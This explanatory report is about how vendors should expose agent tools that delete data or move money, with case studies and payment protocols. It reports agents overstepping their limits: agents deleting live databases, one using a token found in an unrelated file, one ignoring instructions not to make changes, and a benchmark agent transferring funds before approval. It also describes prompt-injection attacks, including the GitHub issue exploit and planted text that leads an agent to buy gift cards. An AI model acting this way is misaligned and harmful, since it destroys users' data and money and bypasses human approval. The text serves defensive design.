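A vendor that wants to be listed in Claude's or ChatGPT's directory must follow the platform's rules as well as its own. Both platforms are strictest about money. Anthropic's directory bars software that transfers money unless Anthropic has agreed in writing. OpenAI's November 2026 rules bar money transfers, cryptocurrency transfers and investment trades.

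OpenAI lets vendors sell only physical goods through ChatGPT, such as shoes but not software subscriptions. Under the guidelines it published in late 2025, most vendors had to send users to their own websites to pay, and only selected partners could use a checkout inside ChatGPT. The agent could find the shoes and choose the size, but the buyer usually had to pay on the shop's site. As with the Gmail draft, the agent prepares the action and a person takes the last step in the vendor's own product.

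Reviewers can easily apply rules about whole categories without estimating losses. But these rules reflect the danger of individual functions rather poorly. The invoicing service from the previous section would have trouble listing its refund function, even with each refund capped at $5, because refunds move money. The ban on transfers wouldn't cover "delete customer" or "export all customers", although a mistaken call to either could cost the business far more. For functions like these, the platforms rely mostly on labels and review.

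OpenAI requires vendors to state explicitly in each tool's annotations whether it only reads, whether it is destructive, and whether it reaches outside systems. Anthropic's directory has also required read-only and destructive labels. Requiring labels removes the ambiguity of a missing one and lets a reviewer compare the vendor's answer with what the tool does. A host can rely more on a label from a reviewed listing than on one from the open registry.

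OpenAI's rules also state that being able to undo an action doesn't by itself make it non-destructive. A tool that moves emails to the trash isn't exempt from the destructive label just because the user has 30 days to retrieve them. This is reasonable because undo only helps if someone notices the mistake in time, and an agent may be working while nobody watches. But it also means that a tool with a careful undo function carries the same warning as a competitor's tool that erases data at once, and a host that reads only annotations will treat them alike. This problem stems more from the protocol, which has no way to express reversibility, than from OpenAI's rule. If vendors could declare an undo period, a platform could keep the warning for both tools and still require stronger confirmation for the permanent one.

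Another OpenAI rule bars generic executors that can run operations the vendor didn't list for review. Without it, a vendor could submit a single tool called "run command", pass review, and let agents do anything the product can do. A SQL tool with full write access, such as BigQuery's `execute_sql`, would be hard to justify under a strict reading of this rule, because nobody can list every operation that SQL allows. A read-only query tool limited to a few tables would be much easier to justify, as would a set of tools that each perform one business action, a design that OWASP and IBM recommend for other reasons.

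Even after a platform reviews a tool, the vendor can change the code behind it without changing its name, description or labels, because the code runs on the vendor's own remote server. Agents may call the tool for years after the review. The platform can ask vendors to report changes and can remove a listing after a complaint, but it can't see inside the vendor's system.

### Servers added by hand

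A directory's rules apply only to what it lists. Users of Claude and ChatGPT can also connect a server by entering its web address, if their plan and their employer's settings allow it. Programmers who use coding agents can install one with a single command. Servers added in either way don't have to meet the rules on money, annotations or executors.

Afsar counted 16,548 such servers in the official registry in mid-July 2026 and 24,135 by 22 August, a net gain of about 195 a day. No platform could review them at that rate with the care that a payment function deserves, and the registry doesn't require it to. Most of the downloads in Stein's study also fall outside the directories, since the study excludes ready-made chatbot connections. The rise of action tools from 27% to 65% therefore happened largely where the platforms' listing rules don't apply. The 1,578 payment servers were public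 whether or not any directory would have accepted them.

Other companies already offer what Google reserves for its partners. Workato, which sells business automation, has a *Gmail MCP server* that can send a draft the agent wrote earlier. Veryfront, which makes a platform for building agents, has a Gmail integration that lets agents send messages and reversibly move them to the trash, but not delete them permanently. The Gmail permission Veryfront requests wouldn't allow permanent deletion anyway, but a less careful developer could request a broader one and expose that function too.

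An employer has more power over this than a directory does. It can restrict which servers its staff connect to, and Google's November release gives administrators further controls over agents in Workspace. A private account has no administrator, so if its user adds a server by hand, the remaining limits are the token's permissions, anything the host does before it forwards a call, and how the vendor handles the function once the call arrives.

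## Should an agent be able to delete things permanently?

A vendor can usually let agents delete things if it keeps the deleted data recoverable for a while and lets only people erase it permanently. Much of the evidence for this comes from an incident in April 2026, when a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car rental firms.

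### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS kept its database with Railway, a cloud company that runs customers' applications and stores their data on volumes, which work like virtual disks. The founder of PocketOS, Jer Crane, described the loss on Saturday 25 April in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and dated it to the previous afternoon. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, events ran as follows:

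1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's test environment when it came across a credential that didn't match.
2. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, which nobody had asked it to do.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway's API a single command, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's identifier. The volume held the live data, and Railway's system deleted it without asking for confirmation.

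The deletion took nine seconds. When Crane asked why it had happened, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment and hadn't checked whether the live environment used the same volume. Models compose such explanations after the fact, so this one is weak evidence of the cause, although it fits the events.

The volume's backups disappeared too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

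Railway then recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's 27 April post reporting the recovery. Crane's article predates the recovery, so anyone relying on it alone would wrongly conclude that PocketOS permanently lost three months of records.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms the main events and explains why the damage was so hard to undo. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but the API deleted volumes immediately. The API call also triggered deletion of the backups, which made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway keeps further copies off-site in case a data centre fails, but Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy the recovery used.

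### An earlier case on Railway's forum

Another Railway customer had run into the same gap eleven days before the PocketOS loss. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) asked for help after deleting the wrong volume through the API on 13 April. Two volumes were attached at the same place, the database wouldn't start, and the customer removed the one with the live data. The customer doesn't mention using an agent.

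A Railway employee replied that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The employee also quoted the warning in Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* that the command permanently deletes the volume and its data. The forum shows only approximate dates, but the reply appears to date from mid-April, before PocketOS lost its data. At least one Railway employee therefore already knew that a customer had lost data through the API.

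A warning in the documentation only helps callers who read it, and the PocketOS agent wrote that it hadn't. The employee also offered antjanlaban no way to recover the data, whereas PocketOS got its data back within three days of a public complaint. Customers can't count on such emergency recovery the way they can count on an undo button.

### What the token allowed

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that nothing warned PocketOS that a token made for domain changes could also delete volumes, and that every Railway token in effect had full power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed. The token on PocketOS's machine covered the whole account, the broadest of four levels. But Abdelwahab concedes that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a token, and that the easiest way to create one gave more access than the work required.

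Crane was wrong about environments, because according to Railway's *Public API*, a project token works only in one environment of one project. A token for the test environment would therefore have blocked the deletion. But PocketOS wanted to manage domains, presumably including those of its live service, and a project token for the live environment could still have deleted the live volume. Railway limited where these tokens worked but not what they could do there, and PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains. Railway hadn't closed this gap by August 2026. When a customer asked on the forum that month for a read-only token to give to an agent, the pinned answer in dimau's *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* was that Railway had none.

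Splitting permissions by type of operation is only a start. *Delete a volume*, a page in the cloud company Akamai's API documentation, lists `volumes:read_write` as the scope needed to delete a volume. Like `files:write`, this scope is too broad. Deletion cannot be undone and should have its own scope.

*Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026), from the data-warehouse company Snowflake, describes a limit that an administrator can place on agents' permissions. An agent can then do only what both this limit and its user's permissions allow, so an analyst who may delete tables can work with an agent that may not. The limit applies only when an agent is active, so Snowflake has to know that an agent is making the request. Railway could not tell this in April, because the agent's call looked like one from any script with the same token.

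Even a token that grants only the permissions a task needs doesn't prevent mistakes within that task. If a user asks an agent to remove unused volumes, the token has to permit deletion, and the agent may delete the wrong one.

### Soft delete on every route

Soft delete lets users undo a deletion for a set period before the vendor erases the data. Railway extended it to the API within a week of the loss and announced the change in *Changelog #0288* (2026) on 1 May. Users now have 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, whether the request came from a person in the dashboard or from a program.

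This would probably have been enough for PocketOS. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, when almost the whole window was left. The service would still have been down until someone restored the database, but the outage might have lasted minutes instead of a weekend.

Other customers might not notice so quickly. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour window closes on Sunday, before the office reopens. In the earlier example, a deletion was worth $2 and had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a $50,000 mistake. If staff catch and undo 90% of the mistakes within two days, each call loses $3 on average. If a 30-day window raises that share to 99%, each call gains $1.50 on average.

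Vendors keep deleted data for very different periods. Replit, which hosts apps that users build with its AI agent, keeps a removed production database for seven days. Roboflow, which sells tools for image recognition, keeps deleted projects in a trash folder for 30 days, according to its *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*.

| Vendor | What the customer deletes | Time to undo | How to undo it |
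|---|---|---|---|
| Railway | A volume | 48 hours | A link that Railway emails to administrators |
| Replit | A production database | 7 days | A request to Replit's support staff |
| Roboflow | A project, version or workflow | 30 days | Dashboard, API or command line |
| Akamai | A volume | None | Not possible |

A long recovery window does not protect against an agent that can end it early. Roboflow lets users empty the trash to delete items immediately, which is useful for a person who is sure. An agent with the same power could delete a project and then empty the trash as the last step of tidying up, even with no attacker involved. Vendors that offer this command should withhold it from agents. On Railway, nobody can shorten the window, and the emailed link alerts a person and lets them cancel the deletion.

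### Backups that outlast the data

Soft delete covers only the object the vendor deletes. If an agent uses SQL to delete every row in a database, the volume still exists, so no recovery window starts. The customer then needs a backup that survived whatever happened to the data.

After the PocketOS case, Railway delayed the deletion of backups as well as volumes. However, Railway's *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and *Back Up and Restore Postgres* advises that only copies exported elsewhere survive the deletion of a volume or project. The Postgres guide shows how to export a copy automatically each night. At Railway's storage price of $0.015 per gigabyte per month, two weeks of daily 10-gigabyte copies cost about $2.10 a month. Keeping them with a different provider is safer still, since a Railway token can't delete them there.

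Restoring a database from a nightly copy loses whatever customers entered after the copy was made. Point-in-time recovery reduces that loss by keeping a continuous record of changes, which the database can replay up to the moment before the mistake. According to Replit's guide to data recovery, its production databases keep seven days of history by default, and some plans allow 28 days.

Replit's restore replaces the live data with the older version, so if an agent's mistake is discovered after three days, the user also loses three days of good entries or has to add them again. Railway creates a second database alongside the first, and the user can copy the missing rows from it. An agent could destroy data with a restore tool like Replit's, so the tool needs the same care as deletion.

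### Staged changes and previews

Railway's dashboard also lets users catch a mistaken deletion before it happens. It collects changes, such as adding a service or removing a database, and applies them only when the user deploys the batch. Before deploying, the user sees a list of the changes and can discard any of them. This suits agents well because a person can judge the combined effect of many steps at once. For example, the removal of a volume would look odd in a list of changes meant to fix a credential.

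Railway had brought this idea into its agent interface a week before the PocketOS loss. Railway (2026) announced an MCP server with seven tools on 17 April. De Arkland's list of them on Railway's blog includes none that deletes a volume directly. One tool applies the staged changes, and Railway labels it destructive so that the host will ask the user first. The PocketOS agent called the ordinary API instead, which neither staged the deletion nor asked for confirmation.

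MainWP, a tool for managing many WordPress websites, uses a preview for single operations. Its server turns a request to delete something into a dry run. MainWP describes two steps:

1. The server works out what the deletion would affect and returns a preview with a one-time confirmation token. Nothing changes yet.
2. The agent shows the user the preview and, if the user agrees, sends the token back. The server deletes only if the operation and its inputs match the preview exactly and the preview is less than five minutes old.

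Without the matching rule, an agent could show the user one deletion and carry out another. The time limit reduces the chance that the data has changed since the user looked. A preview that named the live service using the volume might also have helped PocketOS, since the agent had apparently assumed it was deleting test data.

But the server can't verify that a person saw the preview. MainWP acknowledges that the agent's application, which receives the confirmation token, could treat a vague reply as consent or return the token without asking. For some riskier operations, MainWP's dashboard can require the user to open a link and approve the action outside the conversation with the agent. Users may still approve actions without reading them. MainWP also offers a safe mode in which the server refuses all destructive calls, and recommends it for a customer's first sessions.

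### Two other deletions

Some of the PocketOS remedies would not have helped in another case. In July 2025 Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. By SaaStr's account, the database held 1,206 records of executives and a similar number of company profiles. SaaStr had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, to make no changes. SaaStr hadn't realised that the app used the same database for testing and live data.

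Soft delete of whole databases would have done little if the agent had emptied the database without deleting it. Separate test and live databases would have prevented the loss, and Replit introduced them within days. Its agent now has no permission to modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. Changes to the structure of the test database reach the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit flags any changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

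Fortune (2025) reports that SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, recovered the company's data manually after the agent said a rollback wouldn't work. SaaStr notes that the agent lacked access to Replit's documentation on backups. A vendor can reduce the risk of an agent wrongly saying that data is lost by including undo instructions in the result of each deletion.

The cause of a more recent loss is disputed. In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* because the finished edit had vanished from a server. Sources told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server and the agent had deleted the project. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed their estimate that many hundreds of days' work had been lost, but TV4 confirmed only a technical breakdown. Five days later, *No, AI didn't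 delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4's investigation had found human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved.

The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the season again, but in either case a working copy of the edit on another system would have saved them the trouble. Many companies don't find out that a backup is broken until they need it. Railway recommends that customers regularly test their backups by restoring a copy into a spare database, checking the contents and recording how long the restore took. Soft delete on the server would also have given the company time to recover the edit, whoever deleted it.

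### What recoverable deletion costs

Storing data for a short time usually costs little. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a complaint on Railway's forum, meirelon mentions paying about $0.02 a month for a 116-megabyte volume. At that rate, keeping a terabyte would cost roughly $11 for 48 hours and about $170 for 30 days. These amounts are small compared with the loss of a live database, but they add up for a customer who creates and deletes large test volumes every day.

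Privacy law can limit how long a vendor keeps deleted data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must generally erase someone's personal data without undue delay when that person has a valid claim to erasure, and must respond to the request within a month. A 48-hour recovery window fits easily within these limits. A 30-day trash period is a tighter fit, and backups can keep the data much longer. Railway, for instance, keeps monthly backups for 89 days. A vendor with both a 30-day trash period and 89-day backups could still hold a copy almost four months after the customer deleted the data.

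Some customers also need data deleted immediately, perhaps because someone uploaded a file of medical records by mistake. Railway doesn't allow for this. Its support bot told alfer-svg (2026), in *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, that nobody, including staff, could shorten the 48-hour wait.

That customer hadn't asked for faster erasure on privacy grounds. In August 2026, alfer-svg and meirelon both thought their deletions had failed. Railway's command-line tool had reported each volume as deleted and the API had returned "true", but the volumes still appeared in the list because of the 48-hour wait. Meirelon tried to delete the same volume five different ways. Alfer-svg attached the volume to a new service and deleted that service, then asked Railway to remove the volume by hand without touching a live one with a very similar name.

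An agent could easily make the same mistake with worse results. After finding the volume still listed, it might try something else, and each new attempt could delete the wrong thing. As a simple fix, Meirelon suggested explaining in the success message that Railway had queued the volume for deletion and would keep it for 48 hours.

Users also need to be able to find the undo function. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (Anonymous, 2026) describes a Railway customer who accidentally deleted a test database in July 2026 and tried to recover it by attaching its volume to a service. Railway's tool reported that the volume was attached, but the customer couldn't open it. The volume could be restored only through a link emailed to the administrators, and the data was gone by the time the customer learned this.

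### Exposing deletion and withholding erasure

For the invoicing service described earlier, the vendor could offer agents a `delete_customer` tool that hides one customer's record for 30 days before erasing it. The tool would return the erasure date and a link for restoring the record, and the vendor would email the same link to the account's owner. Agents would have no tool for erasing the record sooner. If the customer validly requested erasure, the owner could erase the record on a settings page after logging in again.

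Withholding permanent deletion from agents inconveniences users very little, since most people who ask an agent to clean up a database want the old records out of the way and don't care whether the vendor erases them today or next month. Those who do care can erase the records themselves on the settings page in about a minute. But the vendor has to apply the rule in its API as well as its MCP server, or an agent that comes across an API token can still erase records immediately.

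One reasonable exception is a temporary file or scratch database that the agent creates during a task. The agent can safely erase it at the end, provided that the vendor's system records what the agent created and blocks it from erasing anything else. Keeping these leftovers for 30 days would add cost and clutter without protecting anyone. The vendor shouldn't extend this exception to everything marked as a test, because SaaStr's test database was also its live one, and PocketOS's agent deleted data it had misidentified as test data.

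## Should an agent be able to move money?

A vendor can let an agent make payments if the payment system only sends payments whose payee and amount a person has approved. Payments have no close equivalent to soft delete, which hides a record but keeps it in the vendor's system. Once a payment arrives, the money is in someone else's account, and getting it back depends on that person or their bank.

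How hard it is to reverse a payment depends on the payment method. A cardholder can dispute a purchase with the bank that issued the card, and the bank can take the money back from the merchant, sometimes weeks later. The merchant may then lose money, since it has often already shipped the goods. With many instant bank transfers, the sender's bank can only ask the recipient's bank to return the money, and a thief will usually have moved it by then. In most cryptocurrencies, only the recipient can send a payment back.

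Suppose one payment in 500 is unintended. If an agent buys $150 of office supplies by card, and disputes and returns undo 60% of the mistakes, the expected loss is 12 cents per purchase. If it pays a $40,000 supplier invoice by instant transfer, and the sender recovers the money in only 5% of such mistakes, the expected loss is $76 per payment, which is probably more than the business saves by not having a clerk make the payment.

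An agent that can move money is an attractive target because a fraudulent payment goes straight to the attacker. By contrast, nobody profited from the deletion of PocketOS's database, and a thief who steals a customer list still has to sell it. The more an agent can spend, the more effort attackers will put into misleading it, so the chance of an unintended call rises along with the possible loss.

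### Five levels of exposure

Vendors can choose among five designs, listed here from least to most exposed.

| Design | What the agent holds | The most it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| No payment tool | Nothing | Nothing through this vendor |
| The agent fills a basket and a person pays on the vendor's page | A basket and a link to the checkout | Nothing, unless the person pays for the wrong basket |
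| One-time credential | A token that works once, at one merchant, for one amount | That amount |
| Standing authority with limits | Permission to pay repeatedly within limits on amount, payee and time | The total limit for each period until the authority ends |
| Free use of an account | A card number, a bank login or an unrestricted key | The whole balance, plus any credit |

The user's role changes most between the one-time credential and the standing authority. With a one-time credential, the user can approve each payment, but with a standing authority the user approves only the limits and the agent chooses the payments. Because the directories ban money transfers, most reviewed tools stay in the first two rows.

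Unrestricted access to an account is hard to justify for any agent, but it is the easiest kind of access to set up. A user who types a card number into a chat gives the agent unrestricted use of the card, whatever the vendor intended.

### How a purchase works under AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, covers one-time credentials and standing authority. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reported that more than 60 firms supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal.

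The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. Other parties therefore check each purchase, and they must do so with ordinary code, because planted text can mislead a language model. Besides the merchant and its payment processor, these parties include a credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, and a "trusted surface", a screen that shows the user the purchase and collects the user's consent. When the user is present, a purchase runs as follows:

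1. The agent fills a basket. The merchant returns a checkout with the items and the price, and signs it digitally so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.
2. The agent drafts two documents, called mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the user is buying, and the payment mandate names the payee, the amount and the card or account. Both contain a fingerprint of the merchant's checkout, a short code that changes if anything in the checkout changes.
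3. The trusted surface shows the user the purchase, and the user signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment credential. The card network may check the mandate too.
5. The agent gives the merchant the credential and the checkout mandate. The merchant checks that the fingerprint matches the checkout it issued, and asks its payment processor to take the payment.
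6. The processor checks that the credential is meant for this checkout, charges the user and returns a signed receipt.

If planted text causes the agent to swap headphones for gift cards after the user has signed, the fingerprint no longer matches and the merchant refuses the order. The mandates and receipts also serve as evidence in a dispute, because they show what each party saw, including the user. The specification leaves open how banks should use that evidence.

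These steps add little when the user is at the screen. According to the specification, an ordinary online checkout can often replace them, since the user approves the final basket either way.

### Purchases with no person present

AP2 is more useful when the user wants the agent to buy something later. *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, from the payment company Worldline, gives the example of asking an agent to buy limited-edition sneakers as soon as they go on sale next Tuesday, if they cost less than €250.

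In this mode the user signs "open" mandates, which set limits instead of a final basket and price. The user can limit the amount of a single payment, the payees, the dates, the number of repeat payments and the total budget. An open mandate also specifies the agent's cryptographic key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without that key. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs the final mandates itself and sends them with the open ones. The merchant and the credential provider then check the purchase against the user's limits.

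A sample mandate in AP2's *Payment Mandate* allows the agent to spend up to $200 at one named shop and expires after an hour. If an attacker misled the agent, it could lose no more than $200, and only to that shop.

These checks confirm that a purchase is within the limits, but not that the user wanted it. A misled agent could still buy a $199 product the user doesn't need. The agent also drafts the limits from its own understanding of the task, so a user who skims the screen may sign limits much looser than the task requires.

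The specification also wrongly relies on the agent not to make several purchases with one open mandate. Under its rules, the agent must not present another mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one, but a misled agent may break that rule. A careful credential provider would therefore keep its own record of the mandates it has accepted.

A developer could also set a spending limit a hundred times too high simply by confusing cents with dollars. AP2 defines the limit on a single payment in whole cents, but an example under that definition reads 100.50, and the example of a total budget reads 1000.00.

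AP2 is still being developed. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, announced that Google had contributed AP2 and that Mastercard had contributed a related system called Verifiable Intent. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that is turning both into a standard. The August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a broader standard for shopping by agents, includes AP2 as an optional extension. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, the extension applies only if both the business and the agent's platform have declared support for it. The number of firms backing AP2 is therefore weak evidence of how many payments use it.

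### The Agentic Commerce Protocol

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) defines the basket, discounts, delivery and checkout as well as the payment, whereas AP2 leaves most of these to other standards, according to xpay's *ACP*. ACP uses a one-time payment credential. According to C# Corner's *OpenAI Launches Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, Powered by Agentic Commerce Protocol*, the user confirms each step and the merchant receives an encrypted token that works only for a specific merchant and amount. The merchant remains the seller and handles returns.

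ACP is still maintained, although OpenAI has retired the product it was made for. Eco's *ACP Agentic Commerce Protocol Explained* reports that OpenAI retired this product, Instant Checkout, which let users buy inside ChatGPT, in March 2026, after only about a dozen Shopify merchants had adopted it. OpenAI then moved towards checkouts that the merchant controls. Josef (2026), in *OpenAI’s agentic commerce shift*, presents this as a more scalable model, although Josef writes for a company that sells checkout services. ACP received a stable revision in April, and Meta has joined OpenAI and Stripe in maintaining it.

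OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November with a wallet for its agents. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), agents can pay without seeing the user's card details, each purchase requires a security check, and the card's usual protections still apply to eligible disputes. Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026) describes the check as a Face ID scan. So far, the wallet is open only to US Pro subscribers. OpenAI chose to have a person authorise every purchase, even though its payment system could have given agents much more freedom.

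### Card networks

*Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) explains that Mastercard's Agent Pay allows only agents registered with Mastercard to make payments, and that they use network tokens in place of the card number. A thief who obtains a token still doesn't have the card number. *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (PYMNTS, 2026) adds that Mastercard wants the token to represent the card the customer chose, so that the customer keeps that card's rewards.

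Birch's main criticism is that registration identifies the agent but doesn't prove who it is acting for or what that person authorised. Registration also doesn't reveal whether the agent has read planted text. Verifiable Intent is meant to fill part of this gap by tracing each action back to the customer's consent.

Mastercard's Agent Pay is widely available. Mastercard says all its card issuers in Europe can now accept Agent Pay payments, and PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Mastercard's partnership with OpenAI includes the service. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa runs a competing scheme with nearly 50 live AI partners. However, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors in October that volumes would remain "very small" through the next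 year. Visa did not disclose how many of its 281 billion annual transactions came from agents.

Other figures suggest that purchases through agents are growing rapidly from almost nothing. Research that Mastercard cited in July estimated that agents were involved in 0.4% of online purchases worldwide and 0.2% of their value. *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reports data from Forter, a fraud-prevention firm, showing that agents' orders around Black Friday were 115 times their level a year earlier.

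The two sources differ on the size of a typical agent purchase. The July estimate implies that agents' purchases were about half as large as the average online purchase. In Forter's data, they averaged $229, compared with about $100 for people buying directly. Muse, a shopping agent that Meta launched in September, may explain part of the difference, since it placed 53% of the agents' orders Forter saw that week. Forter also counts only orders placed with its own customers. If the newer figure is typical, agents are moving towards purchases where a mistake costs more.

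### Approving the exact payee and amount

An approval protects the user only if it covers the payment that goes through. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets out two conditions for this. An attacker who controls the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must apply to exactly one action, with all its details.

Many confirmation prompts fail at least one of the conditions. If the agent writes the text of the prompt, the user may read "pay the electricity bill" and approve a transfer to a stranger. If the approval covers a whole session, the agent can use it for a different payment later. European payment rules already address the second problem for people who pay online by requiring that the code the payer enters work only for the amount and payee shown on the screen. Kodathala and colleagues argue that approvals for agents should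 work the same way.

An agent with the ability to transfer money can do so before it has the required approval. This happened in a simulated bank in *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do banking work. In one task, the agent needed a manager's approval before transferring funds. An agent running Google's Gemini obtained approval for $43,650 and then found evidence that the correct amount was $51,800. It submitted a new request, saw that the request was still pending, and transferred the larger amount anyway. The manager approved the new request three minutes later.

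The $51,800 was apparently the right amount and the manager agreed to it, but the benchmark gave the agent no credit because it transferred the money before getting approval. In another attempt at the same task, Gemini waited for approval and received full credit. A real bank shouldn't rely on the agent to wait. If the transfer function had checked the amount against the approved request, it would have blocked the transfer until the manager approved it.

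Businesses also need rules about which payments require this kind of approval. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol, describes a company whose agent can pay a routine $3,800 invoice from an established supplier without asking. When the agent proposes paying $50,000 to a new supplier, the company's system verifies the payee and the destination account, and two people must approve. Their approval covers only that transaction and doesn't change the agent's own limits.

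Approving payments one at a time is tedious for a business that pays 40 suppliers every Friday. *ActWithin* (2026) proposes one approval for the whole batch. A signed contract fixes the account, recipient, currency, amount and reference for each payment. It also lists permitted replacements and caps how many of them the agent can use. If the cap is two, a misled agent can change at most two of the 40 payments, and only to alternatives the business listed in advance. But the system relies on the contract being correct, so a fake invoice added to the batch before signing will go through like the others.

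### An agent misled for three days

Spending limits matter most when no one approves each payment. Suppose a user lets an agent buy household goods, with limits of $200 per purchase and $500 a week. On Saturday morning, the agent reads a web page with planted instructions and starts buying gift cards for an attacker. The user notices on Tuesday morning. The loss depends on how the payment system applies the limits.

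| How the limits work | The most the attacker can take |
|---|---|
| $200 per purchase with no weekly limit, one purchase every ten minutes | $86,400 |
| $200 per purchase and $500 in any seven days | $500 |
| $200 per purchase and $500 a week, with a new week starting on Monday | $1,000 |
| $200 per purchase and $500 in any seven days for each of ten payees | $5,000 |

The per-purchase limit does almost nothing against this attack. Without a weekly limit, the attacker can make 432 purchases, unless the card runs out of credit first. With one, the attacker only has to split the $500 into three purchases. The per-purchase limit is more useful against a single mistake, such as an agent ordering a $480 blender.

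The weekly limit works only if someone keeps a running total. AP2 requires this for a budget, but the software that checks the mandates may not do it. In mid-2026, Farigate, a product that verifies AP2 payments, recorded budgets and limits on repeat payments but did not yet enforce them, according to its documentation. A user who signed a $500 budget would then have no more protection than in the first row of the table, unless another party enforced the budget.

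The payment provider Dakota points out that when each payee has its own budget, adding a payee can increase an agent's total spending even if nobody raises an existing budget. Dakota therefore requires an overall spending limit before anyone can add a payee. Removing a payee doesn't require one, since it can only reduce what the agent may spend.

Scheduled payments can extend the loss beyond Tuesday. Dakota counts a scheduled payment against the budget for the period in which it falls due. This is sensible for rent, but if the budget were $500 a week, a misled agent could spend $500 immediately and schedule another $500 for each of the next four weeks, $2,500 in total. The user has to cancel the scheduled payments as well as stop the agent.

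An earlier expiry date would help more than a lower limit. AP2 recommends that an open mandate last only as long as the task needs. If the user had signed a one-hour mandate for one purchase at the usual supermarket, the agent would probably have had no authority left to spend money when it read the planted text on Saturday.

Limits also block purchases that users want. An agent with a $200 limit couldn't place the average order in Forter's data. The payment system should therefore ask the user to approve a purchase above the limit. If it refuses the purchase instead, users will raise the limit once and forget about it. Companies also face pressure to raise limits. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that demand was so high that Meta had to get Stripe to raise credit limits.

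### Refunds, payouts and bank details

Vendors that don't sell through agents can still expose functions that move money, such as refunds. Mastercard's merchant guide, *Level 3 Agentic Commerce*, rates permission to start a refund as high risk, the same as permission to complete a purchase. It rates permission to read order history as medium risk and permission to view a basket as low risk.

A refund normally goes back to whoever paid, but that customer may be the attacker. Someone could order a $900 camera, receive it, and send a support message that persuades the merchant's agent to refund the order. Limits on refunds should cover the daily total as well as each refund, and the vendor's system could check that the goods have been returned before it releases the money.

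Stripe's restricted keys can block refunds, but they control only the type of operation, not the amount. If a key permits refunds, the agent can refund one order or hundreds, so the business needs a separate limit on the total.

Payouts need stricter limits because they can go to any account. If a vendor lets agents make payouts at all, it should allow them only to accounts that a person has already approved. It could also hold the first payout to a new account for a day and notify the owner, giving some of the protection that soft delete gives for data.

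Changing bank details doesn't immediately move money, so a spending limit won't prevent it. Suppose an invoicing service prints a business's account number on every invoice, and the business bills $120,000 a month. If an agent replaces that number with an attacker's and nobody notices for two weeks, customers could send the attacker about $56,000. They would be paying real invoices voluntarily, many of them by transfers that are hard to reverse.

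If a list of approved payees identifies a company only by name, such as "Acme Ltd", an attacker who changes Acme's account number will receive the next approved payment. An approval should therefore include the account number, and any change to that number should cancel the approval.

The invoicing vendor could let agents draft refunds and issue small ones up to a daily total, but keep payouts to new accounts and changes to bank details on a settings page that requires a fresh login. After a change to bank details, the vendor should notify the owner at the email address on file and wait two days before printing the new account number on invoices. The owner's email address needs the same protection, because an agent that can change it can redirect those warnings to an attacker.

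## What did the first security incidents show about reading and sharing data?

Three cases from mid-2025 show how tools for reading data can expose it to the wrong people. A bug at Asana, the project management software company, exposed real customers' data. In the GitHub and Supabase cases, researchers demonstrated how an agent could leak private data.

### GitHub: from a public issue to private repositories

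On GitHub, anyone can open an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository (a project's store of code and files). In May 2025 a security company showed how an attacker could use this to reach a user's private repositories. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes these steps:

1. The attacker opens an issue on the user's public repository and plants instructions for an AI agent in it.
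2. The user asks an agent to look at the open issues.
3. The agent reads the planted text and, following it, reads the user's private repositories.
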